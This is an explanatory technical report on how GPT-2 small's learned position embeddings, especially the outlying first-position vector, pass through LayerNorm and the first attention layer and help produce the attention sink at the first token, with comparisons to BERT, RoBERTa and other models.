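# How a transformer's first layer transforms absolute position embeddings, and why later attention favours the first token

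## Background: position, attention scores and the attention sink

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In a language model, it predicts the next token. Its central operation, attention, lets each token draw information from other tokens. Attention by itself takes almost no account of word order, so the designer has to supply order separately. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a learned vector for each position in the text, called a position embedding. The model adds this vector to the vector of the token at that position only once, before the first layer.

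In the trained model, a large share of the attention goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call a position that collects attention like this an attention sink. The position embedding for the first token is a large part of the cause, although the preference is strongest several layers after that embedding enters the model.

### The architecture of GPT-2 small

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained GPT-2 in four sizes. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers and represents each token by a vector of 768 numbers, or coordinates. Radford and colleagues put its size at 117 million parameters; later work usually gives 124 million for the same network. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time, from a vocabulary of 50,257. The model therefore holds two tables at its input, one with 50,257 token embeddings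 and one with 1,024 position embeddings. The vector at position i starts as the sum of an entry from each:

```
x_i = e_i + p_i
```

Here e_i is the token's embedding and p_i is the embedding of its position. The seventh token gets p_7 whether it is a comma or a surname. The position table contains 786,432 parameters, less than one per cent of the model's total.

Each layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network with 3,072 hidden units. Both blocks add their output to the vector at each position and do not replace it. The name for this running sum is the residual stream. Within one layer the steps are:

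```
a_i  = x_i + Attention(LN(x_1), ..., LN(x_i))
x_i' = a_i + MLP(LN(a_i))
```

The MLP works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. Because the blocks only add to the stream, the original e_i + p_i is still one of the summands in the last layer. But a block can cancel part of the stream by adding its negative, and every later block receives only the total.

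LN stands for LayerNorm, which Radford and colleagues placed at the input of each block. For a vector x whose coordinates have mean μ and standard deviation σ, it computes

```
LN(x) = g * (x - μ) / sqrt(σ² + ε) + b_LN
```

where g (the gain) and b_LN (the bias) are learned vectors applied coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm changes what a block receives and leaves the residual stream itself alone. It also discards overall size: doubling every coordinate of x changes the result hardly at all.

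Positions and layers are numbered from 1 in this report, so the first token is at position 1 and the layers run from 1 to 12. Some of the studies number them from 0, and their numbers have been converted to match. Individual coordinates keep the index numbers used in the studies.

### The attention score and its four terms

Every attention block in GPT-2 small has 12 heads, which work in parallel on vectors of 64 coordinates each (12 × 64 = 768). A head has three learned matrices and three learned bias vectors, with which it computes a query, a key and a value at each position. In the notation of Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, which treats vectors as rows:

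```
q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q
k_j = x_j W_K + b_K
v_j = x_j W_V + b_V
```

Their notation leaves out LayerNorm. In the network itself, the x in these three formulas is the residual vector after LayerNorm.

The query belongs to the attending token and the key to the attended one. Their dot product is the attention score, s_ij = q_i · k_j. The head divides each score by √64 = 8 and passes the results through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one:

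```
α_ij = exp(s_ij / 8) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / 8)
```

The head averages the value vectors with these weights to produce its output at position i. The block then joins the outputs of its 12 heads and maps them back to the residual stream with one more matrix.

GPT-2's attention is also causal, so the sum over k runs only up to i and no token can attend to a later one. Position 1 is the only position that every token can attend to, and it can attend only to itself, always with weight 1. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that no other token therefore enters the computation at the first position. In GPT-2, the vector there is a function of e_1 and p_1 alone at every layer.

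Substituting the formulas for q_i and k_j into the score and multiplying out gives four terms.

| Term | Varies with the attending token i | Varies with the attended position j |
|---|---|---|
| (x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)ᵀ | yes | yes |
| (x_i W_Q) b_Kᵀ | yes | no |
| b_Q (x_j W_K)ᵀ | no | yes |
| b_Q b_Kᵀ | no | no |

Softmax responds only to differences between the scores of one attending token. If every score s_ij for a given i rises by the same amount c, the factor exp(c/8) appears in the numerator and in each part of the denominator, and it cancels. The second and fourth terms take the same value for all j, so they cancel too. These are the two terms that contain the key bias b_K, which therefore has no influence on where a head attends. What remains is

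```
s_ij  ~  (x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)ᵀ + Δ_j,     Δ_j = b_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ
```

The first part compares the two tokens. The second, which Ran-Milo and colleagues call the source-agnostic shift, raises or lowers the score toward position j by the same amount for every token that attends. A head in which Δ_1 is much larger than the other shifts therefore favours position 1 before any content is compared. Because the two parts are added, a strong enough match at another position can still outweigh this shift.

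LayerNorm's bias b_LN is a component of every x_i, so every query contains the constant b_LN W_Q as well as b_Q, and both affect the scores in the same way. Δ as defined above includes only the contribution from b_Q. Setting b_Q to zero therefore leaves b_LN W_Q in the queries, which matters when a sink shrinks but doesn't disappear.

### The attention sink

The term "attention sink" came out of a failed attempt to keep a language model running through conversations longer than its training texts. Guangxuan Xiao was working on this problem as an intern at Meta in the summer of 2023, as he recounts in MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*. A running model stores the keys and values of past tokens, and an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention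 Sinks*, using Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. The model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) was 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020.

Attention maps of the smaller Llama-2-7B suggested why four old tokens could matter so much. In layers 1 and 2, the heads mostly attended to nearby tokens, but from layer 3 on they attended heavily to the first token. Deleting that token removed a large part of the softmax denominator, which shifted all the other weights. Xiao borrowed the word "sink" from graph theory, where it means a node with incoming connections but no outgoing ones. Earlier researchers had seen a similar pattern in BERT, an older language model, which attended heavily to separator tokens and full stops.

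Xiao and colleagues attribute the sink to the softmax function. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head must attend to some tokens even when none are relevant. The first tokens are a natural choice because all later tokens can attend to them. This plausibly explains why training would produce a sink, but not how a particular model's weights implement one.

Ran-Milo and colleagues measured the effect in GPT-2 small on 300 inputs: 100 film-review sentences, 100 school mathematics problems and 100 programming tasks, each cut to 40 tokens. They took the attention weight that tokens in the second half of each input give to position 1 and averaged it over all heads in layers 4 to 11. The mean was 0.563, some sixteen times the weight of about 0.034 that an even split would give. If a token at position 30 gives 0.563 of its attention to position 1 and splits the rest evenly among the other 29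 positions, its score toward position 1 must exceed each of the others by about 3.6 after the division by 8, or about 29 before it.

Ran-Milo and colleagues left out layers 1 to 3 and layer 12 because sinks are weaker there, so their figure is somewhat higher than an average over the whole model would be. They also counted only the second half of the input, which lowers the figure. This restriction is reasonable because a token at position 2 can attend to only two positions, and its weight on the first would inflate the result. They report qualitatively similar findings at other input lengths.

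### Massive activations

The residual stream is also unusual at the first position. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few of its coordinates hold values far larger than the rest. They define a coordinate at some position as a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude in the residual stream at that layer. In Llama-2-7B, the largest magnitude was 2,622, the median was 0.2, and at most four of about 40,000 values qualified. GPT-2 is one of the models in which they found massive activations only at the first token. They cite a 2021 paper by Timkey and van Schijndel that had already reported magnitudes up to 3,000 in GPT-2's penultimate layer.

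The values are nearly constant from one text to the next, and the model depends on them. When Sun and colleagues set the four in Llama-2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity, but it stayed at 5.47 when they used the average values instead. The values thus behave like a fixed bias, which suggests that the model uses the first token's vector to store something unrelated to the token itself. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the values to a particular MLP in each model, and within it to a single input coordinate. Once that coordinate is extreme enough, the MLP's output contains massive activations.

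LayerNorm rescales these values before they reach attention. If one coordinate of a 768-coordinate vector is well above zero and the rest are zero, LayerNorm (before gain and bias) turns the large coordinate into √767, about 27.7, and each of the others into about −0.04. The result is the same however large that coordinate is. LayerNorm therefore reduces a massive activation to a moderate size and shrinks everything else in the vector to almost nothing. The key at that position then depends almost entirely on the rows of W_K for the massive coordinates and on constants, so two texts with quite different first words will have almost the same key at position 1.

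### The token or its position

The first token could attract attention because of its identity or its position. Many models begin every text with a special BOS ("beginning of sequence") token and could learn to attend to it. Xiao and colleagues tested whether position matters instead by replacing the four retained tokens with line breaks in Llama-2-13B. Perplexity was 5.60, close to the 5.40 with the original tokens, which supports the explanation based on position. However, Llama-2 has no learned position vectors, so the result does not directly apply to GPT-2's p_1.

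For GPT-2, the answer depends partly on how OpenAI prepared the training text. If every training sequence had opened with the same token, that token's embedding and p_1 would always have occurred together, and nothing in training would have favoured tying the sink to one over the other. In the usual method, which Gu and colleagues describe, developers join all documents end to end with marker tokens at the boundaries and cut the result into pieces of equal length, so a piece can begin anywhere, even mid-sentence. OpenAI packed documents together for GPT-3, the successor model, but its method for GPT-2 is less well documented. According to the tutorial *End of text token in GPT-2*, an end-of-text token closed each training document. Radford and colleagues do not state how they cut the documents into sequences in their sections on data, input and architecture. OpenAI's public code omits the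 training program, as simeneide noted in *Dropout?*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. GPT-2 most likely saw an arbitrary token at position 1 in most of its training sequences, with p_1 as the only constant, but this is an inference from common practice.

Experiments on the trained models give firmer evidence. Gu and colleagues counted the heads in which the first token receives an average weight above 0.3. In GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, 77% of heads pass that threshold on ordinary text, 70% on randomly drawn tokens, and 62% on a single repeated token. When the token is repeated, the token embeddings are all identical, so only the position embeddings can distinguish the positions. On the same repeated-token input, the share falls to zero in the Mistral and Llama models tested, which lack position embeddings of this kind.

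The first token in GPT-2 has p_1 in its vector and no earlier tokens to attend to. Ran-Milo and colleagues separated these two properties in GPT-2 small and found that the preference for the first token depends on the position vector. When they replaced p_1 with p_2 at the first position and left the causal mask unchanged, the first token's share of attention fell from 0.563 to 0.017. When they erased the first token's embedding but kept p_1, the share was 0.561.

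All positions in a head share the same b_Q and W_K, so a large Δ_1 can only come from the vector that arrives at position 1. By layer 4, three attention blocks and three MLPs have each added something to that vector. How does a position embedding added at the input produce a preference for the first token several layers later?

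## What the learned position vectors look like

GPT-2's position table is fixed after training, so anyone can examine all 1,024 vectors without running the model on a text. Most of them lie along a smooth curve, but p_1, the vector for the first position, lies off it.

### A helix in a few dimensions

Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the position vectors of GPT-2 small. Three directions account for about 90% of the variance, and when plotted along those three, the vectors form a helix that runs from the early positions to the late ones. The helix is a simple structure, though a human engineer might store the position more directly, as a count from 1 to 1,024 in a single coordinate, and leave the other 767 to the token. Yedidia left p_1 out of every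 plot because it is always an outlier.

An idealised helix has the formula

```
p_t ≈ c + r cos(ωt) u + r sin(ωt) v + h t w
```

where c is a constant vector and u, v and w are perpendicular directions of length 1. The radius is r, ω sets how fast the helix turns, and h is the distance it advances per position. Each coordinate of p_t is then a sine wave plus a straight line. After subtracting c, the dot product of two position vectors is

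```
(p_s - c) · (p_t - c) = r² cos(ω(s - t)) + h² s t
```

The first term depends only on the distance between the two positions and rises and falls periodically as that distance grows. Others had already noticed sine-like curves in single coordinates and a periodic similarity between the vectors. Yedidia points out that the helix accounts for both.

Yedidia plotted nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, and the helix is clear in all but GPT2-XL, whose curve is only loosely helical. GPT2-XL still has a strong attention sink, so a sink does not require a clean helix. The Stanford helices are shakier and have more turns. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, also found a helix in GPT-2's position vectors. They describe it as high-dimensional, which is consistent with three directions missing roughly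 10% of the variance.

In OpenAI's models, the helix is irregular at the earliest positions. When Yedidia dropped the first 100 positions, the irregularity disappeared and three directions explained substantially more of the variance. The early vectors therefore seem to vary along some directions that the later ones don't, and they also lie further apart from one another.

Nobody has a settled explanation for the helix. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) notes that the sinusoidal pattern is learned, not prescribed by the training procedure, and that it is more concentrated in low frequencies than the fixed sine and cosine vectors of the original 2017 transformer. Readers of Yedidia's post proposed that a helix makes it easy to look back a fixed number of tokens. A step of n positions is always the same rotation in the u–v plane plus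 the same shift along w, wherever the step begins. A straight line has this property too, but LayerNorm rescales every vector to a similar length, which would push distant points on a line together.

GPT-2 small does not seem to need fine distinctions between neighbouring positions. Replacing the position vectors in each group of ten consecutive positions with their average leaves the model's output almost unchanged. Performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100.

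### Separation from the token embeddings

Because the model adds p_i to the token embedding e_i, one word at position 3 could end up with nearly the same vector as another word at position 6. GPT-2 mostly avoids this by keeping position and token information in different directions. About thirty directions capture the position table well, whereas the token table spreads over many more. The main directions of the position table are also largely those in which the token embeddings vary least.

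The separation is visible even in the individual coordinates, where token and position come close to occupying different ones. *positional encoding visualization* (2022) sorted the 768 coordinates by how strongly the position vectors use them and found about 200 active ones, with most of the activity in the first 100. *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* also found that the position structure lines up with single coordinates. The addition e_i + p_i doesn't require this, because token and position directions could be perpendicular and still each mix all 768 coordinates.

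In the position coordinates, the token embeddings have little variance and a mean well away from zero, so nearly every token adds about the same constant. This probably explains why the main position directions overlap slightly with the strongest direction of the token table, since that direction is almost exactly the mean token embedding. Because the offset is nearly the same for every token, it need not obscure the position signal. Its purpose, if it has one, is unknown.

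Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, gives a figure for the separation. The largest cosine similarity between any token embedding and any position embedding is 0.15, and it belongs to a "glitch token", an oddity of the vocabulary. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The length of the sum is therefore close to what Pythagoras' theorem gives for perpendicular vectors:

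```
|e + p| ≈ sqrt(|e|² + |p|²)
```

If e and p are equally long, a cosine of 0.15 makes the true length only about 7% greater than this estimate.

Gibson also uses the approximation to explain why, after roughly the first 100 positions, the position vectors of GPT-2 small, medium and large vary only moderately in length. LayerNorm divides the token's part of the sum by approximately |e + p|. If |p| is about the same constant C at every position, the divisor is about sqrt(|e|² + C²), which depends on the token but not on its position. A token's part then reaches the first attention block at the same strength at position 300 as at position 900. Without stable lengths, every head would receive a mixture of content and position that no linear map could fully separate. Gibson shows that stable lengths would help the model but does not show that training produced them for this reason.

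### The first and last vectors

The lengths are not stable at the start of the text. They are greatest at position 1, fall over the early positions and then level off. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, measured the variance of each position vector, that is, how widely its 768 coordinates scatter around their own mean. For a vector with mean m,

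```
|p_i|² = 768 × (Var(p_i) + m²)
```

so a high variance guarantees a long vector. The variance is nearly constant over most of the table, but it is exceptionally high for p_1 and very low for p_1024.

Variance matters because LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation of the sum e_i + p_i. Kamoda and colleagues found that the covariance between token and position embeddings is small, on average 46 times smaller in magnitude than the variance of a token embedding. The two variances therefore nearly add up:

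```
Var(e_i + p_i) ≈ Var(e_i) + Var(p_i)
```

The position vector p_1 is unusually large, so after LayerNorm it makes up more of the combined vector at position 1, and the first token's own embedding is weaker than it would be at any other position. This also changes the first layer's attention scores toward position 1, and Kamoda and colleagues connect that change with the attention sink.

They suspect that the last vector is undertrained. If no training sequence had a 1,025th token to predict, the output at position 1,024 never contributed to the training loss, and no later position could attend to position 1,024. Then p_1024 received no training signal from prediction and stayed near its random starting values, apart from any shrinkage that the optimiser applied. The first-layer attention scores from the position vectors alone fit this account. The curves for attending positions 1,020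 to 1,023 nearly coincide, while the curve for position 1,024 stays flat around zero.

The amount of training signal cannot explain p_1 in the same way. If the last position has no loss, the vector p_i can affect 1,024 − i predictions in a full-length sequence, which is 1,023 for p_1, 1,022 for p_2 and one for p_1023. Yet the variance of p_1023 looks ordinary, so even one prediction per sequence seems to be enough, and the difference between 1,022 and 1,023 predictions is far too small to make p_1 an outlier. A better candidate is that every later token can attend to the first position, so a distinctive vector there gives later layers a feature they can use to identify that position.

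When Ran-Milo and colleagues replaced p_1 with p_2, the sink vanished, but the swap changed both the length and the direction of the vector, so it does not show which one matters. In another test, they erased the first token's embedding. The first LayerNorm then received only p_1 and removed its length, so the first attention block could respond only to its direction. The sink survived, which hints that direction matters. Length still matters in the residual stream, where it determines how large p_1 is relative to everything the blocks add.

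The first position remains unusual deeper in the network. Ning and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 128 book passages of 1,024 tokens each and found a large spike in vector length at position 1 in the middle layers. This does not show that p_1 causes the spike, because they found a similar one in LLaMA, which adds no position vectors to its input.

### Positional features in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder offers a different way to take the vectors apart. It is a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. For an input vector x it computes

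```
f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂   = W_dec f(x) + b_dec
```

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of f(x) is the activation of one feature, and each feature has its own direction in W_dec. Training reduces the error |x − x̂|² together with a penalty on the total activation, which pushes most entries of f(x) to zero. Researchers hope that the surviving features correspond to meaningful properties of the input.

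The vectors that enter GPT-2 small's first layer are a convenient test, because the right answer is known: each is exactly e + p_i. There are about 51 million combinations of token and position, few enough to list, so one can calculate every feature's activation on all of them. To find the features that encode position, one averages a feature's activation over all tokens at each position and takes the highest of these averages:

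```
score_k = max over i of [ mean over tokens e of f_k(e + p_i) ]
```

One such autoencoder has 24,576 features, 32 for each coordinate of the vector. The scores fall off quickly, and only about 50 features are positional. These are almost entirely separate from the features that respond to tokens, as one would expect when position and token embeddings are nearly perpendicular.

Most positional features cover a range of neighbouring positions. Before the ReLU, their activation is close to a sine wave over positions, and only one crest rises above zero within the training texts. Each of the first few positions, however, has at least one feature to itself, sometimes several, and these features activate more strongly than the later ones. This is because the original vectors for the early positions are too far apart to share a feature, while those for neighbouring later positions are so similar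 that one feature can represent several of them with little error.

The dedicated features therefore reflect the same geometry and are not independent evidence that GPT-2 treats the first position as special. The squared error also favours large vectors, since failing to reconstruct a long p_1 adds more error than failing to reconstruct a short p_80. The count of 50 comes from a few days' exploration of a single autoencoder trained on texts of only 128 tokens. Beyond that length, its reconstructions are worse than random vectors of similar size, and its features activate at late positions as though they were early ones.

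### Other models with learned position vectors

OpenAI's models are not the only ones with a position table. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, compared several families by the average cosine similarity between position vectors at each distance. In GPT-2 this similarity rises and falls periodically at every model size. Elsewhere the pattern depends on the model:

| Family | Training text | Periodic similarity |
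|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | web pages | at all four sizes |
| Galactica | academic papers | in the smaller models; at 6.7 billion parameters, closer to a simple decline with distance |
| OPT | general text | at 350 million parameters, but not at 125 million or at 1.3 billion and above |
| CodeParrot | Python code | at 110 million parameters, in a different pattern from GPT-2's; different again at 1.5 billion |

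In OPT, the smallest model lacks the periodic pattern and the next size up has it, so small size alone does not predict periodicity. Architecture does not determine the pattern either. Luo and Love also examined networks of GPT-2 small's size trained on neuroscience articles, with the text in normal, reversed or permuted order. All three show only a weak decline in similarity up to a distance of about 450 tokens, then a dip below zero and a return to zero.

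These averages reveal little about the first position. With 1,024 vectors, only one of the 924 pairs at a distance of 100 includes p_1, so an extreme p_1 would barely change the average. A model could lose either the periodic pattern or the unusual first vector and keep the other.

*What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (Wang and Chen, 2020) tested how much information about position the vectors contain in GPT-2 and in two encoders, BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Encoders have no causal mask, so their tokens attend in both directions, and they learn by filling in hidden words. Wang and Chen fitted a linear regression to predict a vector's position, and a classifier to decide which of two vectors belongs to the later position. They used 512 positions throughout, so always guessing the middle would give a mean error of 128.

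| Position vectors | Mean error in position | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| Fixed sine and cosine vectors | 0.0 | 5.08% |

Wang and Chen suggest that encoders can work with approximate positions because they use the words on both sides of a masked word, and nearby words are usually enough to predict it. Training details also affect the position vectors. BERT's vectors change abruptly at position 128 because its training began with 128-token sequences and later moved to 512. When Wang and Chen trained a reduced RoBERTa with BERT's smaller batch size, its vectors resembled BERT's but without the abrupt change.

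### Outlier coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa

BERT's first position vector nevertheless stands out, though only in one coordinate. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, ran 20,000 sentences through BERT-base and collected 3.68 million vectors from all its layers. In 96.6% of them, the smallest of the 768 values is at coordinate 557. They traced this back to the input, where coordinate 557 is already the minimum of p_1 and an outlier. The other position vectors and the token embeddings don't have this outlier.

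Coordinate 588 holds the largest value in all of RoBERTa's vectors, and coordinate 77 holds the smallest in 88%. Both are outliers in the fourth position vector, and from there to the end of the table coordinate 588 is the maximum in 99.8% of the position vectors. Unlike BERT's, RoBERTa's outlier is therefore spread along the table and does not mark the first position. BERT always has the same special token, [CLS], at position 1, so ordinary inputs cannot be used to separate the effect of the token from that of its position. RoBERTa's inputs begin with a similar token, but it has outliers at other positions too, so a fixed opening token cannot be the whole explanation.

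Luo and colleagues point to LayerNorm to explain how an outlier in BERT's p_1 reaches every other token. In these models, LayerNorm acts on the residual stream itself, and its gain at coordinate 557 is the largest of all 768 in the first LayerNorm of each of BERT's first three layers. But LayerNorm processes each position separately, so it can only amplify the value a position already has in that coordinate, not carry a value from one position to another. The outliers at p_1 and at the other tokens share a coordinate and a gain, which suggests that they developed together in training, not that one is a copy of the other.

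Luo and colleagues then tested whether the outlier coordinates contain information about position. For each layer they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a token's position from its vector. The probe is almost perfect in the lowest three layers and gets worse higher up. They defined the contribution of coordinate i as

```
c(i) = |w_i × v_i|
```

where w_i is the probe's weight and v_i the value of the coordinate. Coordinate 557 contributes most in every layer of BERT, and coordinate 588 in every layer of RoBERTa.

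This evidence is weaker than it seems. A coordinate with a huge value scores high even with a modest weight. The probe also has no bias term, so it needs some other constant to account for early positions being more common than late ones in short sentences. A large coordinate that hardly changes from token to token would serve as that constant, even if it contained no information about position.

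Luo and colleagues tested this more directly by training two RoBERTa-base models from scratch on English Wikipedia, one with position embeddings and one without. Both were trained for 200,000 steps with identical settings. The model with position embeddings reached a perplexity of 4.3 and developed an outlier at coordinate 81, which holds the largest value in 82.56% of its vectors. This outlier is at neither 77 nor 588, which shows that the choice of coordinate depends on the training run. The model without position embeddings developed no such outlier, and Luo and colleagues conclude that outliers are tied directly to positional information.

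However, the second model's perplexity was 354. An encoder without position embeddings treats each sentence as an unordered bag of words, so removing them also removed most of what the model could have learned. The outliers may be missing because they originate in the position vectors, or because they serve computations that only a competent model develops. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and with only one model per condition, it cannot measure variation between runs. It does show that RoBERTa's architecture and training objective were not enough on their own to produce outliers.

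A fairer test would remove the position table from a model that can do without it, such as a causal language model. These models predict about as well without position embeddings as with them, because the causal mask gives each token a different number of predecessors, which provides some information about order. Luo and colleagues left GPT-2 for future work. GPT-2's outlier coordinates may not be visible in the position table at all, since later layers receive the sum of p_1 and the first-layer MLP's response to it, which Ran-Milo and colleagues approximate as MLP(p_1) + p_1.

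## What the first attention layer does with position

The position vectors pass through the first attention block before they reach the first MLP. The block's input at each position is exactly e_i + p_i, so researchers can work out much of its behaviour from the weights alone. Kamoda and colleagues used this to separate the effects of a token's position and identity on the attention scores. They found that position mostly favours nearby tokens, with an exception at position 1.

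### Folding LayerNorm into the weights

All of LayerNorm's steps except the division by the standard deviation can move into the query and key weights that follow. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix C, the identity minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/768. The gain is a diagonal matrix, and the bias becomes the constant b_LN W_Q once it has passed through W_Q. For the query this gives

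```
LN(x) W_Q + b_Q = (x/σ) W_Q* + b_Q*

W_Q* = C diag(g) W_Q
b_Q* = b_LN W_Q + b_Q
```

where σ is the standard deviation of x, including the tiny constant ε. The key works the same way. The equation is exact, and the merged bias b_Q* includes the contribution from b_LN that Δ leaves out.

The division by σ can't move into the weights because σ depends on the input, whereas the weights are fixed.

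*simply reverse engineering* avoids this by replacing σ with an average value. In its worked example, the scores are consistently 0.5 to 1 too low, because the tokens have less variance than average and the real LayerNorm divides them by a smaller number. An error that is equal for all attended positions cancels in the softmax, so the approximation is good enough for comparing most positions. But it ignores the unusually large σ at position 1. Kamoda and colleagues keep the division by σ in their formula, and their explanation of the first position depends on it.

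### The six terms

With the folded weights, each head needs only one matrix and one vector to compute its scores:

```
A = W_Q* (W_K*)ᵀ
c = b_Q* (W_K*)ᵀ

s_ij  ~  (x_i A x_jᵀ) / (σ_i σ_j)  +  (c x_jᵀ) / σ_j
```

Substituting x_i = e_i + p_i and x_j = e_j + p_j and multiplying out gives six terms.

| Term | Formula | What it combines |
|---|---|---|
| T^ee | e_i A e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) | attending token, attended token |
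| T^pp | p_i A p_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) | attending position, attended position |
| T^pe | p_i A e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) | attending position, attended token |
| T^ep | e_i A p_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) | attending token, attended position |
| T^e | c e_jᵀ / σ_j | query bias, attended token |
| T^p | c p_jᵀ / σ_j | query bias, attended position |

*simply reverse engineering* arrives at a similar list by counting. It splits the query and the key into four parts each (token, position and two biases), which gives 16 products. Eight of them contain a constant on the key side, so they cancel in the softmax. Merging the two query biases reduces the remaining eight to six.

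σ_j divides all six terms, so a large standard deviation at the attended position pulls every part of the score towards zero. σ_i divides only the four terms without the bias. If the attending token has an unusually large σ_i, the two bias terms therefore have more influence on where it attends.

### The preference for nearby tokens

T^p rises almost linearly with the attended position in most heads. This might seem to favour late positions in general, but the causal mask hides everything after the attending token. The highest score still available is then the one closest to it. If T^p is roughly a·j plus a constant, with slope a, then

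```
a·j = a·i - a·(i - j)
```

The term a·i is the same for every attended position, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves a penalty proportional to the distance i − j. GPT-2 has learned something close to ALiBi, in which the designer builds a distance penalty into the attention scores. GPT-2's version needs a constant in the query, since T^p would be zero without one.

The two constants combined in b_Q* have mostly similar effects, and each offsets some of the other's deviations from a straight line. The slope is steepest in heads 3 and 7, followed by head 4 (using the usual numbering from 0 to 11). Head 5 is the exception, as its bias terms favour the first position in particular.

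T^pp oscillates, as one might expect from position vectors that lie on a helix. It tends to be high for nearby tokens but also has peaks further back. In head 0, for a token near position 500, T^pp is about 3 higher around position 150 than at the most recent positions. The bias term outweighs this difference, being over 20 lower at position 150 than at position 500. The net difference of at least 17, divided by 8 in the softmax, gives each recent position more than eight times the weight of position 150. When Kamoda and colleagues applied the softmax to the sum T^p + T^pp, they also found that the weight falls on nearby tokens and almost none of the oscillation remains.

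The attending token itself has little influence on this pattern. For most tokens T^ep is small, and where it is larger, it mainly makes the slope steeper or shallower. In most heads, T^pe leads attending tokens at early positions to favour common tokens and those at late positions to favour rare ones, an odd regularity that nobody has explained.

Nearby tokens are useful in the first layer because GPT-2 often splits a word into several tokens. Kamoda and colleagues looked for heads that could help rejoin the pieces. When "iens" is the attending token, " sap" and "Al" have the highest T^ee scores in head 7 out of all 50,257 tokens, and they would complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". They also tested how well T^ee separates pairs of tokens that occur together in real text from pairs that don't. Head 7 does best, with an average score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a match helps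 only if the missing piece is nearby, and the position terms restrict attention to nearby tokens.

### Checking the prediction on real text

Kamoda and colleagues compared the attention weights predicted by T^p + T^pp with the actual weights on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. For a token at position 501, head 7's actual weights are close to the prediction, and the head attends mostly to the nearest tokens.

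Position alone does not predict where head 1 attends. Kamoda and colleagues attribute this to T^ee, which in head 1 ranges from about −50 to 100 and is highest when the two tokens are identical. T^pp varies only between about −40 and 0 over most positions, so the effect of a repeated token can easily outweigh it. Their text and plot caption differ on whether the predicted or the observed weight falls mainly on the attending token itself, but the prediction fails either way.

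They also measured how much each term matters. They subtracted one term from the scores, recomputed the attention weights and compared them with the original ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

```
D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_j P_j log(P_j / Q_j)
```

Here Q contains the original weights and P contains the weights without the removed term. In heads 1 and 7, removing T^ee, T^pp, T^p or T^e changes the weights considerably, while removing T^pe or T^ep changes them less. The importance of T^e shows that the query bias does more than encode distance. In head 7, T^e has a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so rare tokens tend to attract more attention whatever the attending token is. In head 1, the correlation is −0.31.

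This test can make a term look more important than it is. If two terms largely cancel each other, removing either one changes the weights a lot, although removing both might change them little. GPT-2 has such terms in heads 0, 2, 8 and 11, where T^e tends to be low for the tokens whose average T^ee is high. The ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to which terms one can ignore, but it doesn't measure how much each contributes on its own.

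### The exception at the first position

T^p generally rises with position, but it is exceptionally high at position 1. Kamoda and colleagues attribute this to the large variance of p_1. The score at position 1 is negative before the division by σ_j, so dividing it by a large σ_1 brings it closer to zero, making it higher than the scores of its neighbours.

Invented numbers make the size of the effect easier to see. Suppose that the undivided score c p_jᵀ is −32 at position 1 and rises by 0.1 with each position. Let σ be 4 at position 1 and 1 everywhere else, and ignore all the other terms. The scores are then

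```
position 1:    -32.0 / 4 =  -8.0
position 2:    -31.9 / 1 = -31.9
position 3:    -31.8 / 1 = -31.8
```

Position 1's score is 23.9 higher than position 2's, or about 3 higher after division by 8, so position 1 receives about 20 times as much attention. If the undivided score were +32, the result would be reversed, because dividing by 4 would reduce the score to 8.

The same numbers show why the advantage fades in a long input:

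| Attending position | Weight on position 1 | Weight on position 1 if σ_1 were 1 | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 9% | 10% |
| 100 | 9% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.002% | 0.2% |

At position 100, the first token still has the highest score, at −8, while the nearest token has −22.1. But the other 99 tokens together receive most of the weight. By position 500, the nearest token's score has risen linearly to 17.9, so that token alone gets about 25 times as much attention as the first.

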